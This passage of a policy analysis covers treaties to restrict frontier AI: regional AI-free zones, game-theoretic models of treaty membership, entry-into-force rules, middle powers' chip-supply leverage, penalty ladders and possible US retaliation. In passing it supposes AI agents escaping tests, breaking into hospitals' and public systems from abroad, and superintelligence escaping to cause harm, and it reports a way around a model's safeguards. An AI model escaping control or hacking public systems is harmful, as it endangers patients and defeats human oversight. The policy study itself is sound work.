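| Council of Europe | Framework convention, 2024, not in force as of September 2026 | Guidance for applying the convention |
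| African Union | None specific to AI | Continental AI Strategy, 2024 |
| ASEAN | None specific to AI | Guide on AI governance and ethics, 2024, expanded in 2025 |
| Latin American and Caribbean ministers | None | Santiago Declaration, 2023, and Cartagena Declaration, 2024 |

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a restriction on compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't limit how large a model can be. The Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the Union, so its influence depends mostly on the size of that market.

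The Council of Europe's convention has a wider formal reach because countries outside Europe can join. The United States, Canada and Japan took part in the negotiations, and the Biden administration signed it in September 2024. But the convention would hardly affect frontier developers. Members do not have to apply it to national security, and each can choose how to deal with private companies that are not acting for the state. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore not normally cover a large training run, but it might cover a test in which an agent escaped and shut down a hospital.

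African governments have one older treaty that touches on AI, the African Union's 2014 convention on cybersecurity and personal data, which took nine years to enter into force. Under it, a computer alone should not make important decisions about a person, such as refusing them credit. The Union's non-binding 2024 AI strategy encourages members to write national policies, train specialists and use AI in farming and health care.

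ASEAN's guide is likewise advice to companies and governments. It recommends, for example, that a company decide how much human involvement a system needs based on the harm it could do. Vietnam passed a binding AI law in December 2025, while Singapore still relies largely on voluntary guidance. A common ASEAN treaty would need to satisfy both countries.

The contrast between weapons policy and AI policy is sharpest in Latin America. Its governments created the first nuclear-weapon-free zone in a populated region, and at Belén they called for binding law on autonomous weapons. Yet their AI declarations at Santiago and Cartagena cover ethics, skills and cooperation. The ministers at those meetings mostly deal with science and technology, and they want their countries to have more AI. Campaigners for a cap would have to involve the foreign ministries, which have experience with weapons treaties.

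### What an AI-free zone could and could not do

The members of the Treaty of Tlatelolco mainly feared one another's nuclear weapons and those that outsiders might bring into the region, and a regional ban could deal with both. If the 33 members also forbade training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP on their territory and admitted inspectors to their data centres, the ban would not restrict a developer in Texas, and superintelligence built there would affect Latin America as much as it affected Texas.

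The zone would be more useful if the United States and China later agreed to a cap of their own. Developers would then look for somewhere else to train, perhaps in a large data centre in Brazil or Chile, but the zone would already have closed 33 countries to them, with laws and inspectors in place.

Members would give up investment long before they saw any benefit, to guard against a move by developers that may never happen. This would be a sacrifice for countries like Brazil, which has offered tax relief to attract data centres, and the United Arab Emirates, which is building some of the largest in the world. Members would lose less if Trump carried out his threat to keep American companies from building data centres abroad, but the zone would also prevent less.

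A ban on training could matter most in Europe, which has developers that might catch up if the two superpowers paused. Mistral AI, in France, is the best known. A European zone would stop some of these developers from catching up, and so make the pause last longer. But it is also one of the least likely zones, because European governments would have to restrain companies they have been promoting as a way to reduce dependence on American technology.

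A ban on deployment would be easier to justify, because it would protect people in the region whatever states outside it did. Members could forbid hospitals, banks and power companies to use AI agents that a shared laboratory had not tested. But the ban could not keep out an agent that broke into their systems from abroad.

To address that danger, the region could copy the protocols of Tlatelolco by asking the United States and China to promise that developers on their territory will keep their agents out of members' public systems, and that they will report any break-in within days. The two countries would give up little, since neither claims a right to let private companies hack foreign hospitals. But the United States might refuse, given its objection to the UN's resolutions, and a broken promise would be hard for members to detect, as the Medicare breach showed.

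### How regional efforts fail

Regional rules can contradict each other. The Treaty of Tlatelolco allowed nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes under certain conditions, and Brazil and Argentina long claimed that this let them build their own devices. The South Pacific treaty forbids nuclear explosive devices whatever their purpose. The difference did little harm because nobody in Latin America built a nuclear device. AI companies would face such differences every day. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP counts as a systemic risk in the European Union but is below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier models. If five regions each chose their own threshold and counting method, developers could fairly complain about the confusion, and a later global treaty would have to reconcile all five. Regions could avoid much of this by copying definitions from the same template treaty,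 even if they chose different limits.

Regional bodies can also struggle for lack of money. The commission that checks compliance with Africa's nuclear-weapon-free zone has struggled because many members did not pay their contributions. In April 2025 about 50 African countries endorsed a declaration in Kigali that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI, but it did not set how much each government would contribute. A regional body that inspected data centres would need money for engineers, equipment and travel every year. If its members signed a cap but did not fund the body, companies would soon learn that nobody was checking their compliance.

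A regional agreement's failure is hardest to repair when the region has no producer to bind. West African states can agree never to train a frontier model, and keep that promise, without any developer changing its plans. Their declaration at Freetown gave campaigners support for a treaty on weapons that other countries make, and a declaration on frontier AI could do the same. But it would be a mistake to count such a region as covered in the way Latin America was after Brazil and Argentina accepted inspectors.

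## Setting the terms of entry so that membership grows

A government can want a treaty to succeed and still prefer to stay outside it. If other countries' restrictions on their developers make an AI accident less likely, the outsider is safer too, and its own companies can carry on as before. The best-known analysis of this problem is the economist Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). Nobody can force a sovereign state to join a treaty, and members can withdraw, so Barrett asked which treaties would last if every state did what was best for itself.

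### Why a useful treaty can stop at four members

A simple version of the model has 20 identical states. Each state that adopts restraint loses 100, and its restraint gives a benefit of 30 to every state, including outsiders. A state acting alone would lose 100 to gain 30, so it does nothing. Three states acting together would each gain 90, still less than the 100 they lose. Four would each gain 120, for a net gain of 20. In general, a group's members at least break even once k × b is at least c, where k is the number of members, b is the benefit that one state's restraint gives to each state, and c is the loss to each member.

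None of the four wants to leave. If one did, the other three would no longer cover their costs and would leave too, so the first would lose its net gain of 20. But a fifth state has no reason to join. As a member it would net 50, a gain of 150 minus a cost of 100, while as an outsider it already gets 120 at no cost. The treaty therefore stays at four members.

If all 20 states joined, each would gain 500. With four members, those four gain 20 each and the other sixteen gain 120 each, so the states together get 2,000 out of a possible 10,000. Full membership wouldn't last, because a state that left while the other 19 stayed would gain 570 instead of 500.

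Barrett found that treaties tend to stay small when states have the most to gain from cooperation. If each state's restraint were worth 60 to every state, the treaty would stop growing at two members, because two are enough to cover their costs, although full membership would give each state 1,100. If it were worth 6, the treaty would attract 17 members, but full membership would give each state only 20.

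Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* that economists reached this consensus by working through particular examples. Their own model is more general and doesn't assume a specific form for costs and benefits. An organiser should therefore treat the figure of four members as an illustration of the problem rather than a forecast.

The example also assumes that the benefits of restraint add up, as they would if each new member gave up some risky training runs. The benefits of a ban on superintelligence don't add up this way, because one unrestrained frontier state can cancel everyone else's effort.

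### What a trade penalty changes

Suppose members restrict trade with outsiders, and each member's restrictions cost each outsider 10. The table shows what a state gains by staying out or by joining, depending on how many others already belong.

| Other members | Stay out, no penalty | Stay out, with penalty | Join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 80 | 50 |
| 7 | 210 | 140 | 140 |
| 8 | 240 | 160 | 170 |
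| 12 | 360 | 240 | 290 |
| 19 | 570 | 380 | 500 |

With the penalty, a state gains by joining once eight others belong, whereas without it staying out is always better. Each new member then makes staying out worse for the remaining states, and membership can grow to 20.

The coalition still has to grow from four members to eight, but the fifth, sixth and seventh states would each lose by joining, and the eighth would only break even. A minimum participation clause can solve this problem. If the treaty binds no one until nine states have ratified it, a government that ratifies early doesn't have to restrain its companies while it waits. The ninth state then chooses between a treaty that gives it 170 and no treaty at all.

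At that point, coordination replaces free-riding as the main problem, because each state is willing to join if it expects enough others to join. The treaty can still fail. Ratification takes up parliamentary time and may annoy a powerful ally, so every government may wait for the others to go first.

A participation clause is less convincing without a penalty. Suppose the treaty required all 20 states to ratify and 19 had done so. The last state could refuse, expecting the others to rewrite the clause because they would each gain 470 by going ahead without that state. The last state would then get 570 as an outsider.

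States also have a reason to set the minimum number of members too low. *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, by Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, models states that choose the minimum themselves before deciding whether to join. The resulting coalition includes only some of them. In the 20-state example, a clause that required 12 members would leave room for eight free-riders, and every government might hope to be one of them.

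### What the model leaves out

Real states don't all have the same amount to lose from restraint. Suppose one of the 20 states would lose 1,000 because it hosts the leading developers. Even if the other 19 had joined, it would gain only 220 by joining: 30 from its own restraint and 190 in avoided penalties. The penalty would have to rise from 10 to just over 51 per member to change its decision. A country like Barbados has no frontier training to give up, so it would lose little by joining, but its restraint would also do little for anyone else. A treaty could gain dozens of such members without becoming much more effective.

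Penalties also hurt the states that impose them. If a member lost 5 for every outsider whose trade it restricted, a state would gain by joining only once 12 others belonged, instead of eight. If four founders punished 16 outsiders, each would lose 80, four times what it gained from the treaty. A small coalition would therefore do better to grow before it restricts trade.

Outsiders may also retaliate, and some can offer an attractive club of their own. In November 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The partners included Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had signed the September call for control two months earlier. The United States expected Germany, the Netherlands and the European Commission to follow. These governments could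 still join an AI treaty, but they would have to consider whether they could restrict trade with American AI companies and keep their place in an American supply network.

### Entry rules in four treaties

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Time from opening for signature | Trade measures against outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone, 1987 | 11 states with two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals in 1986 | 15 months | Ban on trade in the chemicals and some products containing them |
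| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Any 65 states | 4 years | Ban on trade in the more dangerous chemicals |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 44 named states | Still waiting after 30 years | None |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate, 1997 | 55 states, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 7 years | None |

The Montreal Protocol comes closest to the model with a trade penalty. It restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Under the two-thirds rule, the treaty could not take effect without most of the biggest users. A year after it took effect, members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and they later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A manufacturer in a country that stayed out would therefore lose customers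 as more countries joined.

Members of the Montreal Protocol could exempt a non-member from the trade ban if it proved it was following the treaty's rules. This exemption made it easier to defend the ban as protection for the ozone layer rather than for members' industries. Taiwan could not join, but it reduced its use of ozone-depleting chemicals, partly to protect its exports. An AI treaty could use a similar exemption for Taiwan's chip industry.

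The penalty alone did not satisfy developing countries, which had done little to cause the damage and wanted cheap refrigerators. They received ten more years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed on a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs. The fund started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million available if countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

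In the 20-state example, existing members can gain by paying a poor state to join. Suppose restraint costs that state 150 and eight others already belong. Joining is worth 110 to it, 30 from its own restraint and 80 from avoided penalties, so it stays out. A payment of 40 would cover the difference. The eight members together gain 240 from its restraint, so they benefit even after paying.

The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI treaty would lack. American officials expected it to prevent so many skin cancers that cutting CFCs would have been worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did the same. The chemical company DuPont was also developing substitutes it could hope to sell as customers gave up CFCs. OpenAI has no comparable substitute to sell in place of a larger model.

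The Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 states to ratify it before it could take effect, but it did not matter which ones. Hungary became the 65th in October 1996, so the treaty was due to take effect the following April, even though the United States and Russia, which had the largest stocks, had not ratified it. Members could not trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members, and after three years the ban would extend to other chemicals with ordinary commercial uses. The American chemical industry estimated that it could lose up to $600 million a year in exports, and it lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. The United States ratified four days before the convention took effect, and Russia ratified that November. The convention now has 193 parties, according to *Article III*, part of the If Anyone Builds It commentary on a draft AI treaty.

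The threat to exports helped persuade US senators to accept the Chemical Weapons Convention, which is encouraging evidence for trade limits. But their government already wanted the treaty and had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so the case doesn't show that similar limits could make a government give up a technology it values.

The test-ban treaty shows the danger of naming the states that must join. Its negotiators listed 44 countries with nuclear reactors, to make sure they included every state able to build a bomb. During the talks, India objected to being on the list and announced that it would not sign. By 2025, 178 states had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 had not, including the United States, China and India. Any one of them can keep the treaty from entering into force. The Treaty of Tlatelolco had a similarly demanding rule, but each member could waive it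 for itself.

The test ban has still had some effect. Its preparatory organisation in Vienna operates more than 300 stations that can detect explosions, and between 1999 and 2025 only North Korea is known to have tested a nuclear weapon. A coalition on AI could likewise set up its inspectorate while it waited for more members, but it would have to start from nothing. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency existed more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it work to do, whereas no such body exists for AI.

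### What simulations of climate clubs found

The economist William Nordhaus tested trade penalties in a 2015 simulation of climate policy that divided the world into 15 regions. Regions that joined a "climate club" had to set a minimum price on carbon emissions, and they charged a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. Nordhaus preferred this to a tariff based on the carbon in each product because it was simpler and put more pressure on outsiders.

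Without a tariff, no sizeable club lasted. When the club required a price of $25 per ton of carbon dioxide, tariffs of a few per cent brought in most of the world. At $100 per ton, even a 10% tariff did not produce a large club, because many regions found it cheaper to pay the tariff than to cut emissions.

If AI treaties work the same way, a modest penalty could be enough to support a requirement to report incidents or test models before sale, since these cost developers relatively little. A training cap that outlawed the next generation of models would need a much larger penalty. Even the favourable results depend on outsiders accepting the tariffs. Nordhaus wanted governments to change trade law so that club members could impose the tariffs without lawful retaliation. An AI coalition would probably have to act before any such change.

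Governments have been slow to try his proposal. The G7 founded a Climate Club in 2022, but it has no common tariff. The European Union's charge on the carbon in imported goods such as steel and cement is closer to what he proposed. Türkiye, which sells a lot to the Union, has passed a law to create its own carbon market, partly so that its exporters can pay at home instead. India has protested against the charge. A large market can influence its neighbours this way, but a country with other customers has more freedom to refuse.

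### How close the September signatories are to the 20% rule

The draft agreement for middle powers combines trade penalties with a participation clause set at 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. The MIRI agreement, by Scher and colleagues, uses a similar incentive. It would let only members own or operate certain AI chips.

The September call gives a rough idea of who might join. The table uses rounded World Bank figures for 2024, with GDP at market exchange rates. World GDP was about $111 trillion and world population about 8.1 billion, so the draft would require states with a combined GDP of about $22 trillion and a combined population of about 1.6 billion.

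| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 countries that signed at launch | 15% | 6% |
| Those 20 and the whole European Union | 24% | 9.5% |
| The 20, India and France | 21% | 25% |
| The 20, the whole Union and India | 28% | 27% |
| The 20, the whole Union, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 28% | 22% |
| The 20, the whole Union and the rest of Africa | 26% | 27% |

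The 20 countries on the list published by Finland's president have about $17 trillion of GDP and just under 500 million people, so they fail both the GDP and population requirements of the test. Adding the rest of the European Union would put them well above the GDP requirement, but they would still be more than 800 million people short of the population requirement. The table omits the nine countries that reportedly endorsed the call later.

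Even these shares are on the high side, because they count every signatory of a non-binding call as a future member of a treaty with trade penalties. The president of the European Commission signed, but her signature commits none of the 19 EU governments that did not sign at the launch. Some of those governments, such as Romania's, have since shown interest.

Adding India, with about 1.45 billion people, to the 20 signatories would meet the population requirement. But India would be hard to recruit because it has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed the American supply-chain declaration in November.

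India would also know how much the coalition needed it. The Kyoto Protocol gave Russia similar bargaining power. After the United States rejected the protocol in 2001, the remaining industrialised countries could not reach the 55% of emissions required for it to take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in 2004, after the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. India could ask for a similarly large favour, such as guaranteed access to advanced chips.

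The coalition could avoid depending on India by recruiting Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil, or most of Africa. It would have to satisfy more governments, but none could hold up the treaty as easily as India could. Many of them would want access to AI systems or help with their costs, as developing countries did in the ozone negotiations. The best argument for the population requirement may be that, without it, a group of rich countries could start the treaty and leave poorer ones to accept terms they had no part in writing.

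The drafters of a real treaty would also need to specify how to measure GDP. India has about 3.5% of the world's GDP at market exchange rates, but about 8% when adjusted for its lower prices. Adjusted figures describe living standards better, but market rates suit this treaty better because an American developer that loses its Indian customers loses the dollar value of their payments.

### Why a share of compute might work better

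The Montreal Protocol could take effect only once its members accounted for a set share of the world's use of the chemicals it restricted. An AI treaty that followed its example would measure members' share of compute. A coalition that met both 20% tests but had few AI chips would take on the burdens of a cap while nearly all the large runs continued elsewhere. If the cap started only when members had, say, 80% of the world's AI compute, it would bind nobody until it could make a real difference.

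The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China about 15%. Its data covered only a fraction of the world total, but if the shares are roughly right, an 80% rule would give the United States a veto. Even a 20% rule would be out of reach for middle powers, since all countries outside the two frontier states had only about 10% between them. Compute is therefore a poor trigger for a coalition that has to start without the frontier states, though it suits a treaty they want.

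The coalition could set a separate condition for each duty to take effect. Incident reporting and shared testing could start with ten members, because they are useful at that size and cost little. Trade penalties could start once members bought enough AI services that losing their business would hurt developers. The cap itself could start once members held a high share of the world's compute. Norway and Kenya could then start work immediately without promising to restrict their own industries while American companies kept training models.

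Measuring the shares would be harder than it was for CFCs, because a chip can be in one country, its owner in another and its user in a third. The treaty should probably count each chip toward the country where it is located, because that country's government can send inspectors. The ozone negotiators avoided later disputes by using figures from 1986, which no country could still change. But data centres are growing so fast that a 2026 baseline could be badly out of date by the time enough countries had joined.

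If the treaty restricted chipmaking instead, negotiators could tie its start to an essential step in production. It might take effect once every state that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, had joined. At present only the Netherlands makes them, and it signed the September call. With the Netherlands as its only member, the treaty would cover about 0.2% of the world's population, far short of the 20% test, but it could still affect every frontier developer's future supply of chips. However, the Dutch government would decide when the treaty started, and Washington would need to persuade only that government not to join.

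## How middle powers can press frontier states, and what it costs them

Dutch control over lithography machines helps an AI treaty only if the Dutch government is willing to withhold the machines from American chipmakers. So far it has restricted sales to China, at the US government's urging, and by late 2026 it was resisting American demands to restrict those sales further.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that middle powers can also use their markets, regional influence and regulation to affect how companies deploy models. But their strongest leverage may come from making things that frontier developers cannot easily buy elsewhere.

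### What middle powers supply

Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to OECD work cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Production can stop if a single input is missing. The shares below are approximate.

| Supplier | Product | Share of world supply | Weakness as leverage |
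|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines | All of it, in 2026 | Machines already sold keep working, and new ones need American parts |
| Japan | Photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print chips | 90% in the early 2020s | Buyers can look for substitutes |
| Japan | Silicon wafers | Half in the early 2020s | Other countries make them too |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | 80% in mid-2025 | The American company Micron makes most of the rest |
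| Taiwan | The most advanced processors | 90% in the early 2020s | Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence |

A Dutch refusal to sell new chipmaking machines would mainly affect factories that chipmakers had not yet equipped. A Japanese ban on photoresist exports would take effect sooner, because photoresist usually keeps for less than a year. But no supplier can take back the chips that American developers already have, and those are enough for very large training runs.

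Japan tried this kind of pressure on South Korea, another middle power, in July 2019, when it tightened export controls on photoresists and two other chipmaking materials during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Korean companies found other sources, including a Belgian one, and their factories kept running. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, after a new Korean government offered to settle the dispute.

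China had more success against the United States. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare earths and the magnets made from them, and Ford stopped work at a Chicago plant for lack of magnets. That summer, Washington lifted restrictions on selling chip-design software to China as part of a deal to restore supplies. This is the best evidence that a supplier can make the United States change its policy. But China doesn't rely on American troops for its defence, and lifting a few export rules is a far smaller concession than halting frontier training.

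Taiwan could do the most damage by withholding its exports, but it is the least likely to try, because it needs American weapons to deter a Chinese invasion. Its main chipmaker, TSMC, also has a factory in Arizona that could keep making some advanced chips as long as it could get materials and maintenance.

MIRI argues that a partial coalition could deter outsiders from building superintelligence if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them, and access to cloud computing. Middle powers have many of the factories, but the leading chip designer, Nvidia, and the largest cloud companies are American. A coalition without the United States would therefore control only part of what MIRI's argument requires.

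### Access to European customers

The European Union, with about 450 million people and a sixth of the world's GDP, is the middle powers' strongest regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model's sale or remove it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

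These powers apply only to models that companies offer in the European Union, so they do not limit training elsewhere. The EU could pass a new law that opened its market only to developers who respected a training cap everywhere. The US government would object that the EU was regulating activity on American territory, and the developers might leave the EU market.

A government can give way quickly under US trade pressure. In June 2025, Canada was about to collect a tax on the revenue of large digital companies, most of them American. Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax, and Canada dropped it two days later.

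### The 2023 controls on chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands and Japan have already taken part in a coalition that restricts compute, though the United States led it and aimed it at China. In October 2022, the United States barred American companies from supplying equipment for advanced chip production in China. Chinese factories could still buy equipment from ASML in the Netherlands and from Tokyo Electron and Nikon in Japan, so American officials pressed both governments to adopt similar rules.

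The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July. On 1 September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's better immersion lithography machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and are a generation behind EUV. Neither government named China in its rules. The Dutch had blocked sales of EUV machines to China since 2019.

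The controls had gaps. Chinese chipmakers bought large amounts of equipment before and after the controls took effect, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a fairly advanced chip that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had made without EUV. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Netherlands and Japan still let their companies repair equipment in advanced Chinese factories, which American companies may not do.

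China still had no EUV machines in late 2026 and had trouble producing advanced chips in large numbers. Three governments had restricted another country's compute without a treaty or that country's consent. An AI coalition could also use parallel export controls, as the G7 did for missile parts.

### Why the same states would struggle against Washington

When the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023, they had American support, and American companies accepted similar losses. If they withheld equipment from American chipmakers, they would be opposing their main military ally and a supplier of parts for their own machines. ASML makes the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego. Washington could block their export, which would leave ASML unable to finish new EUV machines for any customer.

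American law also applies to many goods made in other countries. Under the Foreign Direct Product Rule, the United States claims the right to control a foreign product if its maker used certain American technology or software. In 2020 it extended the rule to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. The Netherlands has no comparable law that lets it control American companies.

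A coalition that wanted to halt AI might accept a shutdown on both sides, since nobody would get new EUV machines. But American developers would still have their existing chips, while ASML would lose most of its revenue. China accounted for about 30% of that revenue in 2025. Most of the rest came from customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, who supply American AI companies or depend on American protection.

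The United States is trying to gain more control over allied suppliers. In April 2026, members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chip equipment for China. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, reports that the deadline could be extended by up to 90 days. If diplomacy failed and further delay would harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict foreign companies directly. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the controls would also cover spare parts and repairs for five named Chinese companies, including Huawei and SMIC.

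A ban on repairs could matter more than a ban on sales, because Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. Without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips from Chinese factories would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). ASML's finance chief estimated that a full ban on repairs would cut the company's revenue by 14–15%. An earlier article, IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk.

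The Dutch government told Politico in November that the reach of the US MATCH Act was unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Dutch members of parliament then wrote to Congress arguing that the bill could weaken the technological lead it was meant to protect (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*).

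The dispute shows that the Netherlands is willing to oppose Washington, at least to defend ASML's sales. An AI coalition would ask it to oppose Washington and give up sales. Dutch officials worry that export bans will push China to build its own machines sooner. The same could happen if the Netherlands cut off the United States, which has more of the necessary companies and engineers than China does.

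### The ladder of penalties

The draft agreement for middle powers sets a penalty for each red line in advance, so outsiders would know what to expect. Because members would act together, none would have to face retaliation alone. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Step | What members could do to the United States | Likely cost to members |
|---|---|---|
| Trade limits on all outsiders | Withhold AI chips, chip equipment and related software, and restrict imports of AI services | Lost sales, and weaker AI products at home |
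| Stronger export controls | Extend the ban to data-centre equipment such as transformers | Losses for more industries |
| Targeted sanctions | Freeze the assets of a developer and refuse to do business with it | Sanctions on their own companies and officials |
| Broad embargo | Stop most trade in goods and services | Shortages and unemployment |
| Economic isolation | Stop nearly all trade and finance | A severe recession, with much of world trade priced in dollars |
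| Claimed right of self-defence | Use force against the project | War with a nuclear power |

The lower steps have precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with non-members, and the 2023 equipment controls show that export licences can slow a large country's chip industry. The drafters also cite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts supplying nuclear materials to states that refuse inspections.

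Embargoes have a less encouraging record. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, Europe and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and stopped much of their trade with Russia. Russia's economy shrank by a little over 1% that year and grew again the next, and the war continued. Middle powers would be trying to isolate an economy more than ten times as large as Russia's, without American help.

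### Would self-defence be lawful?

As the last step in escalating pressure, members would treat extremely dangerous AI research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack. They could then claim a right to use force, for example by bombing a data centre. The argument is that if superintelligence could kill everyone, a state cannot wait until someone has built it.

The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another, with two main exceptions. The Security Council can authorise force, but the United States and China could each veto that. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that even sending weapons to rebels in another country was not an armed attack.

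Some governments, including those of the United States and Britain, believe that a state may strike first if an attack is imminent. Lawyers usually trace this idea to an 1837 raid on the steamer Caroline, after which the US secretary of state wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming". A training run that might produce superintelligence, which might then escape and cause harm, would hardly pass that test. The attackers would also have to show that nothing short of force would work.

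The closest precedent for attacking a data centre in self-defence is discouraging. In June 1981 Israel bombed a nearly finished reactor in Iraq and claimed self-defence against a future nuclear bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. A reactor is also more directly linked to a bomb than a data centre is to superintelligence.

The coalition couldn't solve this problem by writing the right into its own treaty. A treaty doesn't bind states outside it, and under Article 103 of the Charter, a member's Charter duties prevail over its other agreements. If enough governments accepted the coalition's reading, the law might gradually change. But the United States or China could then use the same reading to justify bombing a data centre in Brazil or France.

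The threat is also hard to believe. The drafters themselves have written that a middle power with nuclear weapons could not rely on those weapons to stop AI research, because its red lines would be vague and its only response would be catastrophic. A right of self-defence might therefore gain the coalition little and frighten away governments that would have accepted trade limits.

### Retaliation through trade, defence and technology

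The United States can punish a coalition with tariffs long before anyone considers force. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries with a 10% tariff, rising to 25% in June, because they opposed his attempt to acquire Greenland. Five of the eight later signed the September call for control. Trump withdrew the threat within a week, after stock markets fell, European governments discussed retaliation and NATO's secretary-general offered talks. It is unclear which of these mattered most, but the threat was easier to resist because it targeted several countries at once.

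Losing American protection would frighten many governments more than a tariff would. Japan and South Korea each host tens of thousands of American troops, and Finland has a long border with Russia. In March 2025 Washington stopped sharing some intelligence with Ukraine for about a week, during the war, to make Kyiv more willing to negotiate. Washington could influence a vote on AI without leaving NATO, by delaying a weapons delivery or raising doubts about whether it would defend a particular member.

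China can retaliate too. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands published its equipment rules, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics, would require licences. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government issued an order taking control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers around the world soon warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended the order in November. A coalition that pressed both frontier states might face this kind of retaliation from both.

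The United States could also cut off access to American AI models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners, wherever they lived, from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, including Americans. This was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

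The US government had heard of a way to get around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and that Anthropic restored Fable worldwide about two and a half weeks after the order.

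The order was not a punishment for any foreign government, and the damage was limited because Anthropic's other models stayed available. But a hospital in Rotterdam lost Fable without warning, even though the Netherlands is an ally. If Washington wanted to break up a coalition, it could cut off one member's access to every American frontier model, and that country's companies would fall behind competitors in neighboring countries. The cutoff would also hurt American developers, especially if their foreign customers moved to Chinese models.

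### Picking off members one at a time

Critics of the middle-power draft have pointed out that the United States can deal with members separately instead of confronting the whole coalition. It can offer one a trade deal and threaten another with tariffs, making an early exit attractive to both. China put similar pressure on Lithuania in 2021. After Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under its own name, China blocked Lithuanian goods and pressed European companies to stop using Lithuanian parts.

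The drafters accepted the point and said they had not had time to address it in their first version. They suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. They also argued that a government would be hard to tempt if its leaders truly believed that superintelligence meant extinction, or the end of their state under permanent American or Chinese rule. A government that had joined for more superficial reasons might be easy to win over.

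Penalties for leaving would work better if members also shared their losses. Suppose a coalition has ten equal members, and a member that leaves pays a penalty of 40. If American tariffs cost one member 60 for as long as it stays, it would do better to leave. If all ten share the loss, each pays 6, and the targeted member would do better to stay. But if the United States imposes the same tariffs on all ten, each loses 60 even if they share their losses.

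Since December 2023, a European Union law has allowed the whole Union to respond to economic pressure on one member with tariffs or other restrictions, if a large enough majority of governments agrees. The law was partly a reaction to Lithuania's experience. It doesn't compensate the country under pressure, and it doesn't cover Japan, South Korea or Norway.

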